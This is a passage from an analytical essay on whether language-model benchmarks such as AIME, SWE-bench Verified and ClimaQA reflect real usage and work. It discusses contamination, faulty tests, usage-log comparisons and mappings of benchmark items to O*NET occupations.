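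The answers to public questions are usually public too, which makes contamination likely. Bean and colleagues expect it to happen even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower form of the problem, in which researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, so models become specially suited to it even if nobody trains on its items.

### AIME, a contest without calculators

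AIME is a contest for strong secondary-school students, run by the Mathematical Association of America. It has two 15-problem papers each year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a benchmark maker only needs to copy the 30 problems and the answer key.

The contest's writers chose numbers that candidates could handle without calculators. A simple example, invented here and much easier than a real contest problem, is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 6 or by 10. There are 166 multiples of 6 and 100 multiples of 10, but this counts the 33 multiples of 30 twice, so the answer is 166 + 100 − 33 = 233. If the upper limit were 48,371,906, the method would be the same and the answer would be 11,286,778. No sensible examiner would set the second version, but a person with an actual problem to solve can't choose convenient numbers.

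AIME's lack of awkward numbers should be a less serious flaw when a model can run a calculator or write a short program. Many people use models with such tools.

The exam also has only 30 problems. If a model solves 24 of them, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar problems runs from about 63% to 90%. A small difference between two models on a single year's exam is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the conference review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

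Contamination is also a problem with old AIME questions. *MathArena* compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams and found that many did better on the 2024 exam than expected from their 2025 results, often by 10% to 20%. This is most likely because the 2024 problems were in their training data.

A new exam helps for a while. Students sat the 2025 papers on 6 and 12 February of that year, so models trained earlier could not have seen them, but those trained later could have. *MathArena* found that similar versions of eight problems were already online by then, though these were mostly easy and made no difference to the overall results.

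### SWE-bench, from bug report to scored patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) starts with much more realistic material, the public history of 12 Python projects on GitHub, and turns it into tests of software repair. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature in an "issue", and a programmer proposes a change to the code in a "pull request". If the project's maintainers accept the change, they merge it.

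Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They ran the tests before and after each programmer's fix, and kept a task only if the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. OpenAI later had developers review a sample of the remaining tasks to make SWE-bench Verified.

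| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | 93,139 |
| Merged, linked to an issue and with changes to test files | 11,407 |
| Ran properly, with a test that the fix repaired (SWE-bench) | 2,294 |
| Random sample for human review | 1,699 |
| Passed the review | about 539 |
| Kept in SWE-bench Verified | 500 |

Only about 2.5% of the original pull requests became SWE-bench tasks. The filters favour well-maintained projects and changes that someone had tested. They also leave the tasks unevenly spread across projects. Django, a tool for building websites, and SymPy, an algebra library, supply 54% of the tasks, while Flask, another web tool, supplies only 11.

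For each task, the model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a file of changes to the code). The scoring program restores the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The model succeeds only if it passes the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, without breaking the tests that already passed. A typical task has one test that the fix made pass and 51 that already passed. Passing them all doesn't guarantee that a maintainer would accept the patch.

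One task in the original set requires information that the model isn't given. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that a function ignored an option called "copy" and asked whether this was a mistake. The developers decided to phase the option out with a warning. Jimenez and colleagues leave out comments made after work on a fix begins, since these could give away the solution, so the model is given the user's question but not the decision. The hidden test requires the exact wording of the warning, so a model that made the option work would fail.

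*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI had 93 developers check a sample of SWE-bench tasks for faults. Three developers independently reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. This rule, which OpenAI admits was probably too strict, removed 68.3% of the sample. The reviewers flagged unfair tests in 61.1% of tasks and vague descriptions in 38.3%.

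The cleaning that produced SWE-bench Verified made the benchmark fairer but perhaps less like ordinary work. Vague requests are normal in software development, and part of a programmer's job is to find out what the user wants. The cleaning also reduced the share of long tasks. Reviewers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer at least an hour, compared with 9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

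The best model in the 2023 paper solved 1.96% of SWE-bench. By early 2026 the record on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI began to suspect that the remaining tasks were flawed. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the issue didn't mention.

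In one faulty task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue. Jimenez and colleagues had written an automatic filter to catch this kind of mistake, but the task passed both the filter and three human reviewers. OpenAI deliberately audited problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it comes to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty.

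Contamination was a worse problem. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each to look for signs of memorization. GPT-5.2 produced the exact human fix for one Django problem from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix from its ID number alone. GPT-5 was given the answers and might have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks. OpenAI does not say what share of the tasks each model had memorized.

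Memorization and faulty tests can make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of Django. A model that was better at programming but had never seen Django's later code could easily have failed.

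OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other companies to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though it has its own version with 484 of the tasks. Old Verified scores are still decent evidence of progress from 2% to perhaps 70%, but they don't help much in choosing between two models that both score around 80%.

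### Audits in medicine and programming

Evaluations in medicine also rely on exams. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) reviewed 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024. Only 5% used data from real patient care. The rest used exam questions, invented cases and questions from experts. Nearly half (44.5%) tested medical knowledge, while only one study tested writing prescriptions and one tested assigning billing codes.

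A newer review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), found 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Researchers may well have used real data more often after early 2024. But the two reviews searched differently and may have defined real patient data slightly differently, which could partly explain the rise from 5% to 23%.

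*Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* covers 187 studies of eye medicine, of which 24.1% used real patient data. Another 25.7% did not describe their data well enough to classify, so the true share could be between about a quarter and a half.

All three medical reviews count studies, and many studies can use the same exam, so the reviews are better evidence of what researchers do than of which tests exist. *Position* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit of programming tests, counts benchmarks rather than studies and covers 672 of them from 2014 to 2025. The benchmarks' makers typically collected material from GitHub, the question-and-answer site StackOverflow, and LeetCode, a site for practising coding problems.

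Cao and colleagues found that 79.8% of the benchmarks did nothing about contamination, 46% had no quality check, and 67.1% either left duplicate items in or did not mention removing them. Some makers may have removed duplicates without saying so, but the figures still suggest that the problems in SWE-bench are common. The problems may be milder in SWE-bench than elsewhere, since Jimenez and colleagues ran every test before accepting a task.

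Availability also seems to influence the choice of programming language. Cao and colleagues count 409 benchmarks in Python, or 61% of the 672 in total, and 229 in Java, the next most common language. They report Python's share as 71.5%, apparently because they divided by 572, a total that still appears in parts of the paper.

There are signs of improvement. Cao and colleagues counted 97 new benchmarks in 2025 that used whole software projects, up from 35 in 2024. The number of new benchmarks with manual checks rose from 84 to 193. But the number with flaws also rose, because makers published far more benchmarks overall.

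### In defence of public and artificial items

People found most of these faults because the items were public. OpenAI could check SWE-bench because Jimenez and colleagues had released the tasks, the tests and the human fixes. OpenAI then released its reviewers' notes, so anyone who thinks the filter was too strict can make a different selection. A private benchmark with just as many faults would seem to have fewer, because outsiders could not check its items.

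Corrections can also change results substantially. The original SWE-bench understated models' abilities. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on that version to 33.2% on Verified. Part of the increase came from the shift to shorter tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks.

Benchmark makers can keep using public sources and reduce contamination by replacing the items regularly. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *LiveClin*, which uses published medical case reports. They worked with 239 physicians to turn 1,407 recent reports into 6,605 questions, and they plan to update the set twice a year. The best of the 26 models they tested got 35.7% of cases right. The cases are real and recent, but doctors tend to publish unusual ones, so *LiveClin* probably measures how well models handle rare diseases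 better than how well they handle routine clinic visits.

Artificial tasks have a different advantage, which is control. Real work usually requires several abilities at once, so a failure doesn't show which one was missing. Jimenez and colleagues used artificial conditions to isolate one ability, finding the right code. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks in the normal setup, where a search program chose which files it saw. It solved 4.8% when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human programmer had changed, and 5.9% when they also hid most of the code around the changed lines. No programmer gets such help, but the experiment showed that finding the right code was a large part of the difficulty and that most of the failures had other causes.

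The conversation test works on the same principle. Its makers know what each invented speaker has heard, so they can check whether a model has kept track of it. This would be much harder with a real chat. Scores on artificial tasks are misleading when people treat them as measures of everyday usefulness.

### What better sampling would change

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the range of tasks first and then sample from it, either at random or by taking a set number of items from each part of the range. A small, well-designed set can be better than a large one chosen for convenience. They also recommend checking the items and including variations known to cause models trouble, such as the same question in different words.

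They also prefer new items to reused ones. A maker who reuses a test should analyse its strengths and weaknesses, explain any changes and report scores on both versions. To limit contamination, they suggest searching common training data for the source material and holding some items back.

The maker of a benchmark based on AIME would have to decide what the score should measure. The existing exam is a reasonable, though small, sample for measuring how well a model solves contest problems by hand. To measure mathematical reasoning, the benchmark would also have to include larger numbers, other kinds of answer and problems from outside contests. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems with convenient numbers and 60% of the same problems with awkward ones. It would score 90% on AIME, but 75% on a sample split equally between the two. Reporting the 90% and 60% separately would be better still,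 because the gap shows where the model fails.

*VAR-MATH* (2025) replaces the fixed numbers in problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 with variables, works out each answer as a formula and generates several versions of each problem. Memorising the answer to one version doesn't help a model with the others. However, *VAR-MATH* chooses the new numbers to keep each problem about as hard as before, which may preserve the bias towards convenient arithmetic. To remove that bias, a benchmark maker has to widen the range of numbers on purpose.

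Changing the numbers can change a model's score even on easy problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) produced 50 versions of a GSM8K test by changing names and values while keeping the steps of each solution the same. The small model Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best version than on its worst. Models generally scored lower than on the original GSM8K, though GPT-4o's score hardly changed. The stronger of these 2024 models were already less sensitive to the changes, so the effect might be smaller for current models on a new AIME test.

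Better sampling has drawbacks. Some contest problems work only with their original numbers, and somebody has to check the formulas for the others. Proofs need a grader who can follow an argument. Scores on a modified exam also can't be compared with those of the thousands of students who sat the original. A model builder that wants to avoid these drawbacks could keep AIME as it is and describe the result as a score on short-answer contest problems.

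## Comparisons of benchmark questions with what users ask

Companies still keep most usage logs private, a practice de Vries and colleagues complained about in 2020. But OpenAI and Anthropic now publish counts of what their users ask for, and some users have agreed to share their conversations with researchers. This makes it possible to compare the mix of questions in a benchmark with the mix of requests people make.

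### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers ChatGPT's consumer service from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations. GPT-5 labelled each message by topic, intent and whether it concerned work, using the previous ten messages as context, and no researcher read the conversations. The researchers checked GPT-5's labelling against human judgements on messages from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share.

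Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and exercise plans, was the largest topic, with 28.3% of messages. Writing made up 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. Programming made up only 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. In more than half of the writing messages, users supplied their own text and asked the model to edit, criticise or translate it.

Work accounted for about half of all ChatGPT messages in mid-2024 but less than 30% a year later. The number of work messages more than tripled over that year, but their share fell because other messages grew eightfold. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked the model to produce something, such as a draft or a program, in 40%, and did neither in 11%.

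OpenAI has continued to track what people use ChatGPT for, and its newest figures run to the third quarter of 2026. Practical advice is still the largest category, at 28.1% of requests (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Coding help makes up 4.6%. About one message in five seeks information, roughly the same share as writing (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Work makes up 32.2% of requests, down from 51.6% (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). These figures may not be fully comparable with the 2025 study, since Southern notes that information-seeking rose less in the new data than in the old.

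Anthropic (2026) publishes a similar series about its Claude models, the Anthropic Economic Index. The June 2026 edition covers Claude's chat service and Cowork, a product that people also use for longer tasks, and sorts conversations by their main output. Explanations were the most common output (17% of conversations), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Personal use accounted for around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

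The two companies' figures differ most on coding:

| Source | Service | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Consumer ChatGPT | Messages about programming | 4.2% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Claude.ai | Conversations about tasks from computer and mathematical occupations | 35% |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude chat and Cowork | Conversations whose main output is code or technical work | About 17% |

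Anthropic's own figures differ by a factor of two, probably largely because they use different definitions. For example, someone who asks how a database works is doing a computing task but receives an explanation. Programmers have also been moving to Claude Code, a separate coding product. In the March edition, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai and from the interface that developers use, and found that coding was shifting from Claude.ai to the developer interface.

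Even the lower Claude figure is about four times ChatGPT's, most likely because the two services have different users. About 30% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. The gap is also affected by what OpenAI counts. Its consumer figures leave out the coding product Codex and the versions of ChatGPT for businesses and schools, so they understate use at work, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* acknowledges.

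The companies also differ in whether they count messages or conversations. If one programmer sends 40 messages while fixing a bug, and nine other people send two messages each about dinner, programming makes up 69% of the messages but only 10% of the conversations. Counting messages should therefore raise the share of coding, if anything, so it is unlikely to explain ChatGPT's low figure.

The largest source from outside the companies is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The project sorted 3.4 million conversations into 28 subjects, of which health and medicine was the most common, at one conversation in ten. OpenAI mostly sorts conversations by purpose, so its study could count a request to reword a letter to a doctor as writing, while *State of the Prompt* could count it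 as health. A benchmark of medical exam questions would cover the same subject as that request but not the same purpose.

The benchmarks that companies advertise seem skewed compared with any of these counts. Most of the popular ones test mathematics, at least in part, while practical advice and writing make up about half of consumer ChatGPT requests. But counts of benchmarks and messages are hard to compare, and a proper comparison has to use the same categories for both.

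### Measuring the difference

An early study, *The Shifted and the Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), compared requests to GPT models with the tasks that language-processing researchers usually studied. It found that users often wanted help with design and planning, which researchers had largely neglected.

Later studies follow much the same steps. Researchers collect user requests and benchmark items, draw up one list of categories, and label both sets with it. They then work out what share of each set falls into each category and measure how closely the shares agree. A common measure is cosine similarity. If *u*<sub>k</sub> is the share of user requests in category *k*, and *b*<sub>k</sub> is the share of benchmark items, it is

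Σ *u*<sub>k</sub>*b*<sub>k</sub> / (√Σ *u*<sub>k</sub>² × √Σ *b*<sub>k</sub>²).

The result is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the two sets have no category in common.

Suppose that 50% of requests are for writing, 30% for looking up facts and 20% for advice. A benchmark has 5% writing, 90% fact lookup and 5% advice. The top of the fraction is

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.305.

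The bottom is √0.38 × √0.815, or about 0.557, so the similarity is about 0.55.

That number is hard to interpret by itself. Adding up the absolute differences between the shares and halving the total gives 0.6, which means 60% of the benchmark's items would have to change category for its mix to match the users'.

Cosine similarity also depends on how finely the researchers divide the categories. If they merged fact lookup and advice into one category, "asking", it would make up 50% of users' requests and 95% of the benchmark, with the rest in one other category. The similarity would rise from 0.55 to 0.74, even though no question had changed. Similarities from studies that use different categories are therefore not comparable.

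The measure can also be high when a benchmark leaves out a rare but important kind of request. Suppose 60% of requests are for writing, 35% for facts and 5% for help in a medical emergency. A benchmark with 63% writing, 37% facts and no emergencies would have a similarity above 0.99.

Having no items of some kind is a more serious fault in a benchmark than a poor balance, because no choice of weights can show how a model handles the missing kind. If a benchmark merely has too few writing items, anyone can correct the balance by giving them more weight in the overall score, though this makes the score less precise. For example, if only 50 items in a benchmark of 1,000 involve writing, giving them half the weight makes half the score depend on 50 items. A model that passes 80% of those items has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on them.

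### Questions about the climate

The most detailed comparison so far covers only climate change. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares requests from three sources with a climate benchmark called ClimaQA. It also examines questions that people ask each other and two kinds of text that people write to inform the public.

| Dataset | Contents | Size |
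|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Requests to ChatGPT that concern the climate | 1,706 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Requests to various models that concern the climate | 1,331 |
| ClimateQ&A | Questions from the French public to a climate chatbot | 3,033 |
| ClimaQA-Gold | Benchmark questions annotated by experts | 540 |
| ClimaQA-Silver | Machine-written benchmark questions | 2,543 |
| Reddit | Questions posted in four climate forums | 1,023 |
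| SciDCC | Climate news articles | 7,476 |
| IPCC reports | Paragraphs from the UN climate panel's sixth assessment | 18,889 |

LMSYS-Chat-1M, like WildChat, is a public collection of about a million conversations. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find the climate conversations in both, and kept only the user's first message from each conversation. GPT-5-mini then gave every item up to three ranked labels each for its topic (such as energy transition), the user's intent (such as general advice) and the form of answer the user would want (such as a list). Higher-ranked labels counted for more. With two labels, for example, the first counted for two-thirds and the second for one-third.

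The three sets of user requests covered very similar topics, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98, although the people who use a French climate chatbot probably differ considerably from those who try out models on a research website. Climate policy was among the largest topics in the user requests, which also covered energy, greenhouse gases and public attitudes. The benchmark concentrated on atmospheric science, which made up a share of its questions about 63 percentage points higher than its share of user requests. It had almost nothing on policy or the energy transition.

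Fact lookup made up about 60% of the benchmark, roughly 40 percentage points more than its share of users' requests. Users more often wanted advice or help with a piece of writing. The benchmark's expected answers were a single value, a brief statement or a choice from several options, whereas users mostly wanted paragraphs and lists.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only items on atmospheric science, to check whether the difference in intent arose because that topic lends itself to factual questions. The differences in intent and answer form remained. People who ask about the atmosphere evidently want something other than a quick fact more often than the benchmark suggests.

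The 60% figure may be somewhat too high. Liu and colleagues give the example of a ClimaQA question about how Arctic low clouds contribute to the Earth's energy budget, which the model labelled as fact lookup. It labelled a fairly similar question, about how a change in supersaturation would affect cloud droplets, as reasoning. To test the labels, six people annotated a sample of 150 items. For intent, the overlap between their labels and the model's averaged 0.74, where 1 means identical labels. Errors on that scale could shift the 60% noticeably, but would probably not remove the 40-point gap.

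The comparison of answer forms is less reliable. Benchmark makers decide whether each item is multiple choice, so its form is known, but the form a user wanted is only a model's estimate. A question with a one-line answer could easily be labelled "concise paragraph" because chatbots usually reply in paragraphs.

The study's main weakness is that its benchmark questions all come from one project, ClimaQA. Language models generated both versions of ClimaQA from textbooks, so the close match between them doesn't confirm that climate benchmarks in general have this bias. Liu and colleagues used ClimaQA because they found few other well-made question sets on the subject. ClimaQA's makers set out to test graduate-level climate science, so they had no particular reason to include carbon taxes, and their benchmark may serve that purpose well. The study is evidence against using ClimaQA to choose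 a chatbot for the general public.

Real users sometimes ask exam questions. One of the WildChat requests is a multiple-choice question about water management, and another is a long assignment on fitting a curve to carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa. Students presumably pasted in both. A realistic benchmark would therefore keep some exam questions, in about the proportion that students send them.

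### Public sources that resemble real requests

Liu and colleagues also tested whether people ask each other the same things they ask a chatbot. They compared the Reddit questions with the three sets of user requests, and every pair of datasets had a topic similarity of at least 0.85. Reddit users also wanted similar kinds of answers to chatbot users, mostly paragraphs and lists.

Their intents matched less well. About 37% of the Reddit questions called for reasoning about causes, as did 33% of those put to the French climate chatbot. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more requests for practical writing, such as emails and reports, probably because few people would ask strangers on a forum to write these for them.

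Benchmark makers can find fairly representative questions in public sources such as Reddit, without access to a company's logs. ClimaQA's range is narrow because it draws on textbooks, which are only one kind of public source.

Forum questions are harder to turn into a benchmark, though, because they rarely have an agreed answer. Liu and colleagues suggest drawing questions from the IPCC reports, which are authoritative, official scientific assessments. The topics in these reports resembled those in the four sets of questions, with similarities of 0.82 to 0.88, although the reports covered public awareness and communication much less. The climate news articles were a poorer match and leaned towards biodiversity.

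This suggestion solves only part of the problem. The reports cover the topics users ask about, but they consist of statements rather than requests, so they can't match what users want a model to do. If a benchmark maker turned each paragraph into a question with a short answer, the benchmark would cover policy and energy but still test mostly fact lookup. Questions that ask for advice or a draft would need a different way of scoring.

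### Uses with no benchmark

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, looked for gaps in benchmark coverage across all kinds of use. They began with a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, chose the job tasks that ChatGPT could plausibly help workers finish in half the time, and sorted these into six capabilities. They then used a dataset in which Anthropic had matched more than four million Claude prompts to O*NET tasks. The 100 most common tasks accounted for just over half of the prompts, and Miller and Tang assigned each to one or more of the six capabilities.

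The researchers compiled a list of about 20 benchmarks from the release notes and technical documents of seven model builders. They compared each benchmark with five qualities that users might want, such as clear answers and saved time. They found suitable benchmarks for three of the capabilities, and found more for a fourth by searching the research literature and leaderboards.

| Capability | Share of use in the 100 tasks | Benchmark they preferred |
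|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generation | 25.5% | Chatbot Arena, creative writing |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
| Summarisation | 16.6% | MRCR |
| Data structuring | 4.0% | None |

The shares add up to 187% because many tasks fall under several capabilities. Correcting existing software, for example, counts in full as both technical assistance and reviewing work. The shares also describe only the 100 tasks, so the only certain conclusion about all the prompts is that about 30% of them involve reviewing work.

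Miller and Tang found no widely used benchmark for reviewing work or for data structuring, so reweighting existing benchmarks can't fill these gaps. Reviewing work includes checking homework, improving the tone of an email and suggesting changes to a report. Data structuring includes converting references from one citation style to another.

But the gap in reviewing is probably narrower than it looks. Much of the reviewing in their data must be checking and repairing software, which SWE-bench tests at least partly. The gap is clearer for reviewing prose, and the ChatGPT data provides independent evidence that this matters, since more than 10% of messages asked the model to edit or criticise a text the user had supplied.

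The other capabilities may be less well covered than they appear in the table. MRCR tests whether a model can retrieve the right passage from among closely similar ones hidden in a long artificial text. That skill is useful for working with long documents, but a model could have it and still write a poor summary. WebDev Arena, in which people compare websites built by models, covers only a small part of technical assistance.

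All these results depend heavily on the two researchers' judgement. They devised the capability categories, assigned tasks to them and chose the benchmarks. They saw only O*NET descriptions such as "modify existing software", not the users' prompts, and wrote an example prompt to illustrate each pairing of a task with a capability. Different coders could easily have merged reviewing with technical assistance, which would have removed the largest gap from the table.

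The usage shares also come from one company, whose users include an unusually large number of programmers. Miller and Tang suggest that counts of prompts exaggerate the importance of coding, because programmers send many prompts in a row while other workers send fewer and more varied ones. They cite a survey in which 88% of employees who use AI at work had non-technical jobs. If ChatGPT's shares were used instead of Claude's, technical assistance would almost certainly lose first place to writing and advice, but there would still be no benchmarks for reviewing prose or restructuring data.

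### What usage logs leave out

Logs contain only the requests that people thought worth making. If a model does a job badly, people stop asking, and the job disappears from the data. For example, the share of image requests in ChatGPT rose after OpenAI added better image generation, although people presumably wanted pictures before. A benchmark matched to the earlier logs would have had few image tasks, so developers would have had little reason to improve at them.

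Anthropic's survey suggests that management may be a similar case. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions. Many respondents named judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks. Some managers may have tried Claude for such work and given up, and others may never have tried. The two groups look the same in the logs, and anyone building a benchmark of unmet needs would have to rely on interviews or on lists of what people do at work.

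In *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, EconoTimes reports on an Anthropic study of more than 200,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions, but scientists in a survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A benchmark that matched the mix of tasks in these sessions would give the most weight to data analysis, which scientists already hand over to Claude.

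Data on what users ask also has gaps because WildChat and the Rutgers panel include only people who chose to share their conversations. Someone with an embarrassing illness or a confidential contract is less likely to agree, or may share only harmless chats. Liu and colleagues add that English speakers dominate their public data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that public datasets lean towards casual use.

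Company data avoids some of this bias, but outsiders have little control over it. Companies choose the categories and which products to include, and their published analyses often address their own questions, as Anthropic concedes. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of Claude use. It collected the data and gave the groups aggregate results, which they analysed independently. This is an improvement, though the groups still had to trust Anthropic's data collection.

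The date of a log also matters because what users ask changes during the year. US tax questions made up eight times as large a share of Claude conversations on 14 April 2026 as on an average day in May. Earlier editions of the Economic Index relied on seven-day samples, which could include or miss such a spike. A full year of data is a much safer basis for a benchmark that builders may use for years.

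Researchers lose more information when they reduce a conversation to a single request. Liu and colleagues kept only opening messages, which simplified the comparison with benchmark questions. But the median Claude chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, and much of the user's effort goes into corrections and changes of mind. A benchmark could match the opening messages perfectly and still omit these later messages.

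How often users ask a question is also a poor guide to its stakes, and so is the length of the conversation. Claude conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as much text as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. A benchmark maker who wants to weight questions by possible harm has to judge that harm using information from outside the log.

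Finally, chat logs don't record what happens after the conversation. Chatterji and colleagues had a model estimate from the messages whether users were satisfied, which is useful for spotting obvious failures. But people often ask because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily notice a mistake. A student who receives a convincing but wrong explanation of fractions may thank the model, and the error will appear only in the next test.

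## Comparisons of benchmarks with the labour market

Employment statistics cover everything employers pay people to do, including work that does not appear in usage logs because nobody has yet tried giving it to a model. Several groups have compared benchmarks with jobs, mostly by sorting test items into O*NET categories.

### From a test item to an occupation

O*NET describes work at several levels of detail. *Working with AI* (2025) reports that the database has about 1,000 occupations and 19,000 tasks, with each task belonging to one occupation. The tasks fall under about 2,000 detailed work activities, which many occupations share. These activities fall under 332 intermediate ones, which in turn fall under 41 general ones, such as "Getting Information".

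Researchers categorise an item by giving a language model its text and the list of categories, then asking which ones apply. Suppose the item is to compare a bank statement with a company's ledger, correct the ledger and email the finance manager about any missing payments. The labelling model might put it in the job family "Business and Financial Operations", under accountants and their task of preparing adjusting journal entries. It would also count towards general activities such as getting information, processing information and communicating with colleagues.

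### Coverage and emphasis

Coverage is the share of categories that a benchmark touches, and emphasis is the share of its items in each category. If *n*<sub>k</sub> items fall in category *k*, there are *K* categories, and a category needs at least *m* items to count, then

coverage = (number of categories with *n*<sub>k</sub> ≥ *m*) / *K*

emphasis on *k* = *n*<sub>k</sub> / Σ *n*<sub>j</sub>.

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 items across ten job families, with 955 in programming and five in each of the other nine. Its coverage of job families is 100%, even if a family needs five items to count as covered, but 95.5% of the items test programming. A model that solves 90% of the programming items and 20% of the rest would score about 87%, or 27% if every family counted equally.

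A benchmark can also have many items for an occupation that all test the same small part of the job. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) matches 114 items in a business benchmark to economists, but those items cover only two of the ten intermediate activities relevant to the occupation.

### Agent benchmarks and American jobs

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as clicking through a website or running code, and reacts to the results. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (March 2026), compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in O*NET. They left out single-step tests, so their results provide little evidence about exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU.

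GPT-5 did the mapping. To save money, the researchers drew items from each large benchmark in batches of five until new batches added few new categories, which left 10,288 items. As a result, three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) supply about two-thirds of the 72,342 tasks but only a seventh of the sample. The sample probably gives a fairer picture, since WebShop's online-shopping tasks alone make up 17% of the full set.

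Together the benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 general work activities (85.4%). Activities are easier to cover because one task can involve several of them. The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to how many job families it covers. WebShop's 12,251 tasks cover two, while the 220 tasks in GDPval, a benchmark built from professional work, cover 11.

The items were distributed much less evenly. The great majority were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment according to Wang and colleagues. They classed 88% of management work as digital, but only 1.4% of the items covered management.

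Management's 1.4% is a share of 19,179 "examples", nearly twice the number of items in the sample, so the researchers apparently counted an item once for each job family it related to. If so, the management examples, about 270 in all, come from at most 2.6% of the sampled items. The 88% comes from a model that had to label every O*NET task either digital or physical. Supervising staff is neither, so some of management's "digital" work may consist of talking to people.

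Wang and colleagues' figure of 7.6% for computing and mathematics looks too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) gives 3.4%, and the Bureau gave the same figure for 2024, the year of the data that Wang and colleagues used. The researchers may have counted some workers several times. The Bureau's employment projections use about 800 occupations, some of which O*NET subdivides, and the researchers may have assigned an occupation's full headcount to each of its subdivisions. Using the lower figure would make the over-representation of programming about twice as large.

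The researchers found that benchmarks concentrate on two work activities, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", which they say together cover less than 5% of employment (their separate figures, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%). About 5% is a normal share for two activities, because the researchers divided employment among 41 activities according to each one's importance in each job, giving the average activity 2.4%. A small share also doesn't mean that few people do the activity, since nearly everyone has to get information at work. The stronger finding is that benchmarks contain very little interaction with other people, a whole group of activities found in most jobs.

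People also checked GPT-5's mapping. The paper's main text describes a sample of 90 items, on which two annotators and the model agreed 90.9% of the time about job families and 89.3% about activities. An appendix instead describes three graduate students who checked 20 items from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. The results are similar, but the students judged answers the model had already given, which makes agreement more likely than if they had mapped the items themselves.

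The disagreements were often about vague items such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media because of its subject or to computing because someone has to program it. Such cases could shift computing's share somewhat, but an error rate of around 10% is too small to explain the overall concentration.

### Mercor's map

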